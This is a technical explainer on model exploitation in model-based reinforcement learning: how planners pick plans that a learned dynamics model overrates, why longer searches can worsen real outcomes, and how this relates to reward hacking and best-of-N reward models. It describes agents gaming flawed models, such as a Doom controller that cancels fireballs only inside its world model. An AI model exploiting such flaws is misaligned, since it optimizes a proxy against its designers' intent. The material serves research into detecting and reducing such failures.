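# Model exploitation: why planners exploit learned dynamics models, and why MuZero suffers less in board games

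## Learned dynamics models and how agents plan with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward from its environment over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Recent papers often call it a world model. The agent can use the model to try out actions before taking them in the real environment. Model exploitation is a failure specific to planning with a learned model. It occurs when the planner chooses a plan because the model overestimates its reward, and the plan then does worse in the real environment than the model predicted.

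### States, rewards and values

A wheeled robot in one room has to reach a charging dock in the next, through a single door. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system evolves. The robot's state is roughly its position, heading and speed; how it got there doesn't matter. An action is a command for one time step, such as "forward" or "turn left". The reward is a number the robot receives after each step, here 1 on the step that reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

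The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount g between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …

With g = 0.9, a route that reaches the dock on the fifth step earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A detour that takes nine steps earns 0.9⁸, about 0.43, so the shorter route is better. Researchers also describe a discount by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), which is ten steps for g = 0.9. Rewards much further away than that count for little.

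The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state. If the policy follows the shortest route, a state one step from the dock has value 1, the state before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the values keep shrinking back through the door to the starting point. Each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s) = r + g·V(s′), which is the Bellman equation. When the outcome of an action is random, the equation averages over the possible next states. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

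An agent that has only V needs a model to predict where each action would lead before it can compare actions, whereas an agent that has Q can pick the action with the highest Q-value without a model.

### Learning without a model and with one

Model-free methods take the second route. Q-learning, the classic example, corrects its estimate of Q after every real step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + g·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

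Here α is a small learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The algorithm never predicts where the robot will go. It needs a great deal of experience, since the robot in the example learns nothing useful until it first goes through the door and onto the dock by chance.

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review how much data learning takes on real robots, drawing largely on their own experiments. Many popular algorithms need millions of training steps, which often means millions of real interactions. Model-free methods that can reuse old data need about ten times less data than those that cannot, and model-based methods may reduce the amount by another factor of ten. In one pair of experiments, a robot arm took a little over two hours to learn to stack Lego blocks with a model-free method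 and about ten minutes with a model-based one. A four-legged robot learned to walk from two hours of data without a model, while other work that used a model needed only five minutes of data.

These are not controlled comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues note that the gap in training time tends to shrink as the task becomes more varied, because the model-based method in the Lego case needs proportionately more data for each new starting position. Still, the model-based methods consistently need fewer real trials, which is the main reason people want models.

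A second reason is that a model can be reused. If someone moves the dock, every value the robot has learned is out of date, but its wheels still respond to commands in the same way. The same review describes robot work that trained a model to predict camera images from actions, without any reward. A person then gave the robot a picture of the desired outcome, and the robot searched for actions whose predicted images came close to it. One model could serve many tasks, whereas a model-free learner would have needed a new policy for each.

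### Three ways of planning with a model

A planner, in the broad sense, is any procedure that chooses actions by optimizing predicted return under a model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) distinguishes planners that work at the moment of decision from those that work in the background, using the model to generate extra training data.

The most direct planner searches over sequences of actions. The usual algorithm is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over sequences of H actions, where H is the horizon, and repeats four steps:

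1. Draw N action sequences from the distribution.
2. Run each one through the model from the current state, feeding every predicted state back in to get the next, and add up the predicted reward. Such a simulated run is called a rollout.
3. Keep the K sequences with the best predicted outcome, the "elites".
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.

In the experiments of *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), N was 300, K was 10 and the loop ran 15 times, for a total of 4,500 simulated sequences per decision. The reward for reaching the dock would guide this search poorly, since almost every short sequence scores zero. Many planners therefore score a sequence by how close it ends to the goal. The planner in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) minimizes half the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal state, both in the model's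 internal representation. It treats the model as a black box, using only the predicted end point and no information about how the prediction would change if the actions changed slightly. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) argues that ignoring this information is wasteful, because a neural network can supply it.

In model predictive control, the robot searches for a good sequence of actions, executes only the first, observes its new state and searches again. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that replanning limits compounding error, in which the model's mistakes grow as it runs on its own outputs. A fresh observation at every step stops these mistakes from accumulating over the whole task, but they can still accumulate within a single search. Replanning also takes time.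 Ibarz and colleagues report that CEM needs tens of milliseconds per decision even on a fast graphics processor, and a walking robot moves during that time. In one of their systems, the planner therefore started from the state that the model predicted for the moment when planning would finish.

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, plans in the background. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), after every real step the agent makes a Q-learning update from the observed transition, updates the model from the same transition, and then makes K further Q-learning updates on simulated transitions. For each simulated transition, it picks a state and action that it has met before and takes the reward and next state from the model.

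In the example, when the robot first reaches the dock, plain Q-learning raises the value of only the last state-action pair. Each further drive extends the increase back by one step. With Dyna, simulated updates can carry the value back through the door to the start while the robot stands still. Sutton said explicitly that the model might often be incorrect, but he thought planning remained worthwhile as long as simulated experience took little time and effort compared with real experience.

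*Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025) compares the same model-free learner trained with no simulated data, with 400 simulated rollouts, and with 800. The agent learned faster with more rollouts from the model, and with 800 it reached the required average reward in 180 episodes. All three versions ended with nearly the same reward.

Tree search is the third way, and it suits problems with a limited set of moves at each step, especially board games. The current state is the root of the tree. Each possible action leads to a new node, which holds the state that the model predicts, and the algorithm adds nodes until it has used up its search budget. It then plays the first move of the most promising path, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Searching every path is impractical, since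 four actions over ten steps already make more than a million paths. Practical versions such as Monte Carlo tree search focus on the branches that look best so far, and use a learned value function to estimate how the game will go beyond the edge of the tree.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, plans this way using the exact rules of the game as its model. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) contrasts it with its successor MuZero, which runs the same kind of search on a learned model. Every position in AlphaZero's search tree is the one its moves lead to, while a node ten moves deep in a learned model's tree is a prediction based on nine earlier predictions.

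### Training the model, and where the planner takes it

An ordinary dynamics model comes from supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a network to label photographs. First the agent, a person or a simple script acts in the environment, and the computer stores each transition: state, action, reward, next state. Whatever chose those actions is the behaviour policy. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ of a function f to make the total squared error over the stored data as small as possible:

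minimize over θ: Σ ‖f(s, a; θ) − s′‖²

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists two other models that can be fit to the same data: a backward model, which predicts what came before a state, and an inverse model, which infers the action from two successive states. An agent needs a forward model to look ahead.

Two features of this approach cause problems later. The first is that the model is trained to predict one step at a time. Every training example starts from a state that really occurred, whereas in a rollout only the first state is real. Ibarz and colleagues warn that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact, even where the one-step error is small. If a robot clips a door frame in reality but just misses it in the model, its real and predicted positions will end up quite different.

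The sum also includes only the stored data. Suppose a person has steered the robot back and forth through the door for an afternoon. The data contain thousands of transitions from the doorway and the middle of the room, and next to none in which the robot drives straight at the wall. An error at the wall adds almost nothing to the sum, so training does almost nothing to remove it. The model may well predict that "forward" moves the robot forward at the wall, as it does everywhere else.

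A planner is not, by default, restricted to behaviour that is common in the model's training data. If the data come from a person driving through a doorway, CEM in its standard form still draws its first action sequences from a broad distribution that ignores how the person drove, so some of them head for the wall. Tree search can try moves that no sensible player would make and that are therefore scarce in records of sensible games. More fundamentally, a planner can improve on the policy that collected the data only by doing something that policy did not do, which means relying on the model where it has the least training data. Dyna in its original form is a partial exception, since its simulated steps start from states and actions that the agent has already encountered and go only one step further.

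Gammelli and colleagues endorse the basic recipe (collect data, fit a model, plan) only for fairly well-behaved systems whose data cover the possible states and actions well. For other systems, they expect the optimizer to exploit model errors that make a plan look good, sometimes with catastrophic results.

Experience up to 2019 gave this pessimism some support. The robots that planned with predicted camera images performed inconsistently, and Ibarz and colleagues blamed a planner that exploited inaccuracies in the model and the reward. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed that agents with learned models lagged behind well-tuned model-free ones on Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents, and even needed more data.

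The same paper introduced MuZero, whose model learns to predict only rewards, values and moves. Without being given the rules of any game, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was already superhuman, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. During training, the model ran forward only five steps at a time, and searches took about a tenth of a second per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move in Go, a hundred times as long, it still did as well as AlphaZero searching with the true rules. MuZero's search optimizes against a learned model just as CEM does, so the argument about the wall ought to apply to it too.

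## What model exploitation is and how it differs from ordinary prediction error

A learned model can be wrong in many places, but its errors harm the planner only when they change which plan looks best. For example, the wheeled robot might start in front of the wall, with the charging dock on the far side. The route through the door earns about 0.66, and driving straight at the wall earns nothing. But the model has almost no training data from the wall, so it predicts that "forward" works there too. In the model, the straight route reaches the dock on the third step and earns 0.9², or 0.81. Because 0.81 is higher than 0.66, the planner drives the robot into the wall.

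Ibarz and colleagues describe model exploitation as the search finding the parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

### Two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition about rankings. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state, and J(π, T) is the expected return of policy π if the environment behaves as T describes. The reward function stays the same throughout. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

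J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′)

Let T be the real environment, T′ the learned model, π the route through the door and π′ the drive at the wall. The route π scores 0.66 in both T and T′, while the drive π′ scores 0 in T and 0.81 in T′. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and one such pair is enough to make it exploitable.

Under this definition, a model can get every return wrong and still be safe. The paper gives an example with three states, two actions and a discount of 0.9, in which the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in one particular state. The policies differ only in how often they choose the action that tends to lead to that state. One wrong model replaces each true transition with a purely random one 30% of the time. Solving the Bellman equations with the paper's numbers gives a true return of 5.70 and a predicted return of 4.85 for a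 policy that always takes the better action. For a policy that always takes the worse action, the true return is 1.23 and the predicted return is 1.86. Both predictions are wrong, but the planner still picks the right policy.

Two other wrong models in the same example, found by a random computer search, do put policies in the wrong order. The usual measure of a model's error is the largest share of probability it puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. That share is 0.81 for the first model and 0.64 for the second, so the second is more accurate by this measure, but it is far worse for planning. The largest reversal, meaning the margin by which one policy beats another in reality but loses to it in the model, is 0.66 for the first model and 4.35 for the second.

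The definition does not require the planner to search for errors, and it also covers pessimistic errors. If the model predicts a wall where there is open floor, the planner ignores a shortcut and wrongly ranks the door route above it. Because the door route works as predicted, the robot observes no error and never collects the data that would correct the model.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses the term just as broadly. Its examples include an agent that teleports through the walls of a simulated maze and a robotaxi that kept driving while dragging a pedestrian trapped under it. The robotaxi fits the ranking definition, since driving on looked better than stopping and was much worse. But the planner would have made the same mistake if it had compared only those two options, because its model didn't account for a person under the car. In the maze, a wider search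 makes exploitation more likely because the agent is more likely to find a wall it can pass through.

### Bias, compounding error, distribution shift and overfitting

Researchers use several related terms for problems that often occur together with model exploitation, but exploitation and any one of these problems can each occur without the other.

Model bias is error that leans consistently in one direction. The model that replaces 30% of every transition with chance is biased because it understates every tendency in the environment, but it doesn't mislead a planner choosing among the policies in the example. Unbiased errors, which average out to zero, can still lead a planner to pick a bad plan, as the arithmetic further down shows.

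Compounding error doesn't require a planner. If the model predicts fifty steps of a drive that a person chose in advance, the prediction will drift away from the robot's real position, but no plans were compared, so there was nothing to exploit. When the robot is touching the wall and the dock is right behind the wall, a single wrong step is enough to make the wrong plan look best, so exploitation can happen before any error has had time to grow.

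Distribution shift occurs when a system meets situations that differ from those in its training data. Ibarz and colleagues found that a grasping robot's success fell by 5% within as few as 800 grasps because its fingers had worn down. No search for high predicted reward caused this shift, but planners can also cause one themselves. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a world model to correct a robot's policy while it runs, notes that implausible candidate actions push the model off its training distribution and produce errors that the planner can exploit. Its planner therefore samples candidates close to the actions the existing policy would take, which reduces the exploitation without eliminating it.

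Exploitation can also occur entirely inside the training data. Suppose two corridors lead to the dock, and people block the robot on 20% of trips through corridor A and 25% of trips through corridor B. The data contain ten trips through each. By chance, people blocked the robot three times in A and only once in B, so the model estimates 30% for A and 10% for B. The planner therefore picks B, the worse corridor, even though both are familiar from the data.

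This last case is planner overfitting, in which chance patterns in a small dataset make a plan look good. Overfitting doesn't always lead to exploitation. If the data had contained one meeting in A and three in B, the prediction for A would have been too optimistic (10% instead of 20%), but the planner would have chosen the right corridor. Exploitation can also happen without overfitting, as it does in hand-written simulators, which aren't fitted to data. Roboticists have known since at least the 1990s that controllers tuned in simulation exploit discrepancies between the simulator and real physics, and they call the resulting loss in performance the sim-to-real gap.

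### Choosing the best of many noisy predictions

A planner acts on the plan with the highest predicted return, and a high prediction is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose the true values of plans and the model's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan's predicted value is its true value plus the error. Variances add, so predicted values have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The planner draws N plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for N = 10 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, so the chosen plan's predicted value is on average about 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.2 with ten plans and 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6 with a thousand.

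True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of any prediction is true value and half is error. The true value of the chosen plan is about 1.1 with ten plans and 2.3 with a thousand. On average the plan falls short of its prediction, and the gap grows as the planner searches more plans. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this optimistic bias the "optimizer's curse", after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. More search still helps in this example because the true value also rises, though the model's errors keep it below the 3.2 that the planner would reach with a perfect model and a thousand plans.

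Now add a rare flaw. One plan in 1,000 has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of −5, like a fast route through a wall. Ordinary plans practically never reach a prediction of 10, which is seven standard deviations out, so the planner picks a flawed plan whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing none is 0.999ᴺ. The expected true value is that chance times the earlier result, minus 5 times the chance of drawing at least one:

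- N = 10: 0.990 × 1.09 − 0.010 × 5 ≈ 1.0
- N = 100: 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5 ≈ 1.1
- N = 1,000: 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 5 ≈ −2.3

| Plans compared | Predicted value, no flaw | True value, no flaw | Predicted value, with flaw | True value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |

With the flaw, the true value peaks at about 1.3 when the planner compares roughly 45 plans and then falls, while the predicted value keeps rising. An engineer who tested this planner with ten plans would measure 1.03 instead of 1.09 and would probably not notice the flaw.

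Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this for language models, where a common method is to generate N answers and let a learned reward model pick one. A defect in the top fraction of scores has almost no effect until N is about one divided by that fraction, or about 1,000 in the example. They also show that, when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them, the result as N grows depends on the shape of the error distribution. With normally distributed errors, the chosen answer approaches the best possible one. If large errors die out more slowly, as in the Laplace distribution, quality levels off somewhere above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, quality eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

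Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find the same split when true values have no upper limit. Selecting ever higher scores gives ever higher true value if the error has sufficiently light tails, but no gain over the average if the tails are heavy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Both results assume that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. It is even less safe for planners, because most training data contains few crashes and collisions, so a model is likely to be most wrong about the plans that end in them. Gui and colleagues show that when errors vary most among the worst candidates, a long search can do worse than a random pick, even if the errors are normally distributed.

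Their evidence from real language models is milder. On public collections of answers, they found few such failures, all in code generation. They provoked one in a controlled test by showing a reward model the answers to maths problems without the questions. Its picks were correct most often when it chose among four candidates, and about 6 percentage points less often when it chose among 256. Neither paper measured the errors of dynamics models.

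### Where the name comes from

Researchers observed model exploitation before it had that name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. A controller had to move the cart to a target as fast as possible without dropping the pole. A simple linear controller, built from 20 data points, could balance the pole and bring the cart to the target from short distances. Schneider used it to collect 50 data points near the balanced position and fitted a more flexible model to them. He then computed the best action for every state on a grid, treating the model as correct.

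The resulting plan worked from 12 units away but crashed from further out because the best path in the model strayed far from the pole angles and speeds in the data. From 17 units, both the linear controller and the planner failed. A planner that took the model's uncertainty into account succeeded from there on its first attempt, with a value of 12,393 on Schneider's cost function. Two more rounds of data collection reduced this to 6,270. In his title, "exploiting" means making good use of the uncertainty estimates, which is almost the opposite of what the word came to mean.

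According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the usual terms in the early 2010s were "model bias" and "compounding error". As deep learning brought in more flexible models, researchers began to write of policies "exploiting" the regions where a model was uncertain, but the phrase "model exploitation" took hold only after two papers from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, discusses the problem under the heading "Cheating the World Model". By 2020, Ibarz and colleagues were calling model exploitation a well-known challenge. A 2026 survey, also called *World Models*, uses the term for a policy that adapts to flaws in the learned model instead of to the real environment.

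### The controller that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game *Doom*. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 games.

They first recorded 10,000 games with random actions. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The second network output a probability distribution over possible next frames, and sampling from it repeatedly produced a playable imitation of the game. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this imitation. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller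 and kept adjusting them towards those that survived longest. This training procedure is the planner, in the broad sense of the word.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could put it out by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute these tricks to the controller's ability to reach states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, which is a bit like letting a player read and manipulate the game engine's memory.

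Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a trick that depends on the model responding in one exact way stops working when the responses vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
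| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random actions score about 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. So at the two lowest temperatures, the controller scores nearly perfectly in the model but no better than random actions in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it beats the best leaderboard entry and scores higher in the real game than in the model it was trained in, which at that temperature is harder than the real one.

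The top row is the most striking, but the fireball trick is a clearer example of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so almost any controller survives to the end. The model is bad, but it gives nearly every policy the same score, so evolution had almost no differences to select on. With the fireball trick, the controller's score depended on what it did.

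This remedy also requires testing in the real environment. Because the score in the model falls steadily as the temperature rises, Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting only by playing the real game. Hundreds of test games are easy to run in *Doom* but hard to run on a robot.

Learned models have improved since, and exploitation is not always visible. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by adjusting actions along the model's gradients. Its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to short rollouts and replanning at every step. The comparison covers only one task. It also covers only the final policy, so it would not reveal a better policy that the model undervalued.

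### Why an imperfect model always gets some pair wrong

Better models make reversed pairs rarer or smaller, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that under mild conditions they cannot eliminate them. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way, or at least one is trivial, meaning every policy has the same return under it.

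The theorem adds to the definition by showing that when two models order policies differently, ties can never be their only disagreement. In a tie, one model gives two policies equal returns and the other gives them slightly different ones, which is harmless.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation. Solving it expresses the return as a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so each policy has a direction of steepest improvement under each model. If these directions differ at some policy in the open subset, then some small change to that policy raises its return under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step in the direction of that change and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, a property of such ratios implies that they agree at all policies. The two models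 are then equivalent, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

The result still holds when the planner is restricted to the set of all policies within some margin of the best return, or to the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

This result does not cover finite sets of policies. In a two-state task, the paper considers three policies: one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Their order is the same whatever the transitions are, so no dynamics model, however inaccurate, can mislead a planner choosing among them. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow an imperfect model that changes some comparisons without reversing any.

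### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent scores highly on a reward function that imperfectly captures what its designers want, but doesn't do what they want. Skalse and colleagues defined it formally in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later borrowed the form of their definition. They call two reward functions hackable if, in the same environment, some pair of policies is ranked one way under the first and the opposite way under the second. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers reward hacking, and it yields the earlier result by Skalse and colleagues that hacking is unavoidable on policy sets that contain an open subset.

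Every exploitable pair of models also yields a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose the real environment and the model rank two policies differently, with π better in reality and π′ better in the model. For each state and action, we can count how often each policy chooses that action in that state in the real environment, giving later steps less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these counts times the rewards. The new reward for each state and action is the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is always positive. Under the original reward π still wins, so the two rewards are hackable. For the robot, the new reward would be positive for pushing against the wall and negative for using the door. Nobody would write such a reward, and the argument shows only that one exists.

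The converse does not hold. Imagine a machine with two buttons, a reward function that gives 1 for each press of the first button, and another that gives 1 for each press of the second. With a discount of 0.9, always pressing the first button has a return of 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and always pressing the second button has the reverse. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But each policy's return depends only on which button it presses, so no error in predicting the machine's next state can change either ranking.

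The distinction matters when people try to correct a model by judging its simulations. *RENEW* shows two simulated runs through a maze, one of which reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person who is asked which run does the task better may well choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploitation. The same person would reject that run if asked which one is physically realistic.

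The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly cover a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. It also counts every reversal, however small, and the two policies in its proof are a tiny step apart, so their returns may differ very little. To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper also considers only reversals above a chosen size, and derives a "safe horizon" within which none of these can occur.

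The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it. In the arithmetic above, a flaw in one plan out of a thousand hardly affected a planner that compared ten plans but ruined one that compared a thousand. How often real searches end at such plans has to be measured, and *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) does so for CEM on published world models.

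## When a longer search makes the plan worse

An optimizer can adjust the colours in a mosaic of blocks until an image classifier gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.99, even though the picture still looks like a mosaic to a person. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* treats planning as the same kind of search. The action sequence corresponds to the image, the goal to the label "cat", and the predicted distance between the end of the plan and the goal (the predicted cost) to the classifier's score. An adversarial plan reaches the goal according to the model but fails when the agent executes it.

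If the comparison is right, more planning can do harm, as it did in the earlier arithmetic with a rare flaw.

### A reactor, a running cheetah and a denoising penalty

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, had already called planning an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one test, the task was to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a limit. They trained a network on about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers, then optimized a valve schedule for the next 30 hours with 10,000 gradient steps. The schedule switched the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the outcome was far from the prediction and the pressure went over the limit.

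They also tracked a single plan as the optimizer worked on it, on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With a gradient-based optimizer, the true reward fell over the iterations while the predicted reward stayed high. With CEM, the effect was weaker. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, neither optimizer exploited the model, which was already very good after a few episodes.

Their remedy penalizes plans that look unlike the recorded data. They added random noise to recorded states and actions and trained a second network, g, to remove it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser is

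g(x) = x + σ²·∇log p(x)

where x is a short stretch of states and actions and p(x) is how common such stretches are in the (noisy) data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more familiar behaviour, and it tends to be large for a stretch far from anything in the data. The planner maximizes the predicted return minus α·‖g(x) − x‖², summed over the plan, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

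On Half-cheetah, with models trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though both figures varied by about 3,000 between runs. The gradient-based optimizer failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. However, agents that used the penalty from the start of training learned to run within a couple of episodes and then stopped improving after about ten. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration, since the penalty also discourages useful new behaviour.

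### Executing the plan after every iteration

More recent planners often work from camera images. Their latent world models predict the features that an image encoder would compute for a future frame, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted features match those of a goal image. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tests three such models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, using versions that other researchers trained and published.

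In the main experiments, CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refitted its distribution to the best 30 sequences. A plan consisted of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicted one state per block. The agent normally executes only the mean of the final distribution, but here the researchers executed the mean after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They compared the predicted cost with the true cost, which is the same distance measured on the frame the simulator reached.

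On the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. The decline was smaller on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube (0.68 to 0.64), and on TwoRoom, another navigation task (0.80 to 0.77).

CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 Wall problems, but even its best single iteration solved only about 83, so no single stopping point works for all the problems. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122, and this share, 52%, is the planner's adversarial rate. In every case where the researchers could compare the earlier working plan with the later failing one, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so bad luck in the sampling does not explain the losses.

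They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a relative of CEM that averages all the sampled sequences, weighting those with low predicted cost more heavily. Each entry below gives the adversarial rate and the number of problems lost out of those solved at some iteration.

| Task and model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
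| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT, LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
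| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Seven of the rates are 14% or higher, and the other six are 8% or lower. A rate of a few per cent may not mean much, because it counts every lost problem, including those where the plan was only just good enough and then changed slightly. Rates of 47% or 68% are hard to explain by such borderline cases.

### Why six of the thirteen hardly suffer

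A longer search is safe when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the predicted cost as the true cost plus an error. If the errors are independent of the true costs and have a typical size of σ, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is on average at most 2σ·√(2 ln N) worse than the best of N candidates. For the 9,000 candidates of a full CEM search, this limit is about 8.5σ, and quadrupling the search raises it only to 9.2σ, so a larger search does little harm when σ is tiny. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, but CEM chooses each new batch using the predicted costs of the previous one, including their errors, so the researchers tested the idea directly.

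They predicted in advance that giving CEM four times as many samples would lower both the predicted and the true cost on PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, but not on the robot-arm benchmark Metaworld. The correlation between the changes in predicted and true cost was 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM on PushT, against −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. With DINO-WM, the larger search solved 70 of 96 PushT problems instead of 62, and 43 of 112 Metaworld problems instead of 45. The results for JEPA-WM were less clear, and the number of Metaworld problems it solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

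Their most convincing experiment kept the PushT tasks and the planner the same and made only the model worse, by storing its prediction network at lower numerical precision. For each failure, they checked whether the model predicted a lower cost for a known working solution than for any plan CEM had tried. If so, the search had missed a solution that it would have chosen. Otherwise, the model's predicted costs were at fault. With DINO-WM, these model errors accounted for 22% of the failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and all of them at 3 bits. A planner's vulnerability therefore depends on its model's accuracy as well as the task.

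The type of search matters too. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran two planners on the same DINO-WM model of PointMaze. CEM left practically no gap between predicted and true cost, which fits its 0% in the table, while the gap kept growing with a gradient-based planner. But in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026), two other models of the Cube task gained from more gradient steps. Between 10 and 200 steps, success rose from 66.1% to 72.7% with one model and from 66.3% to 79.1% with the other.

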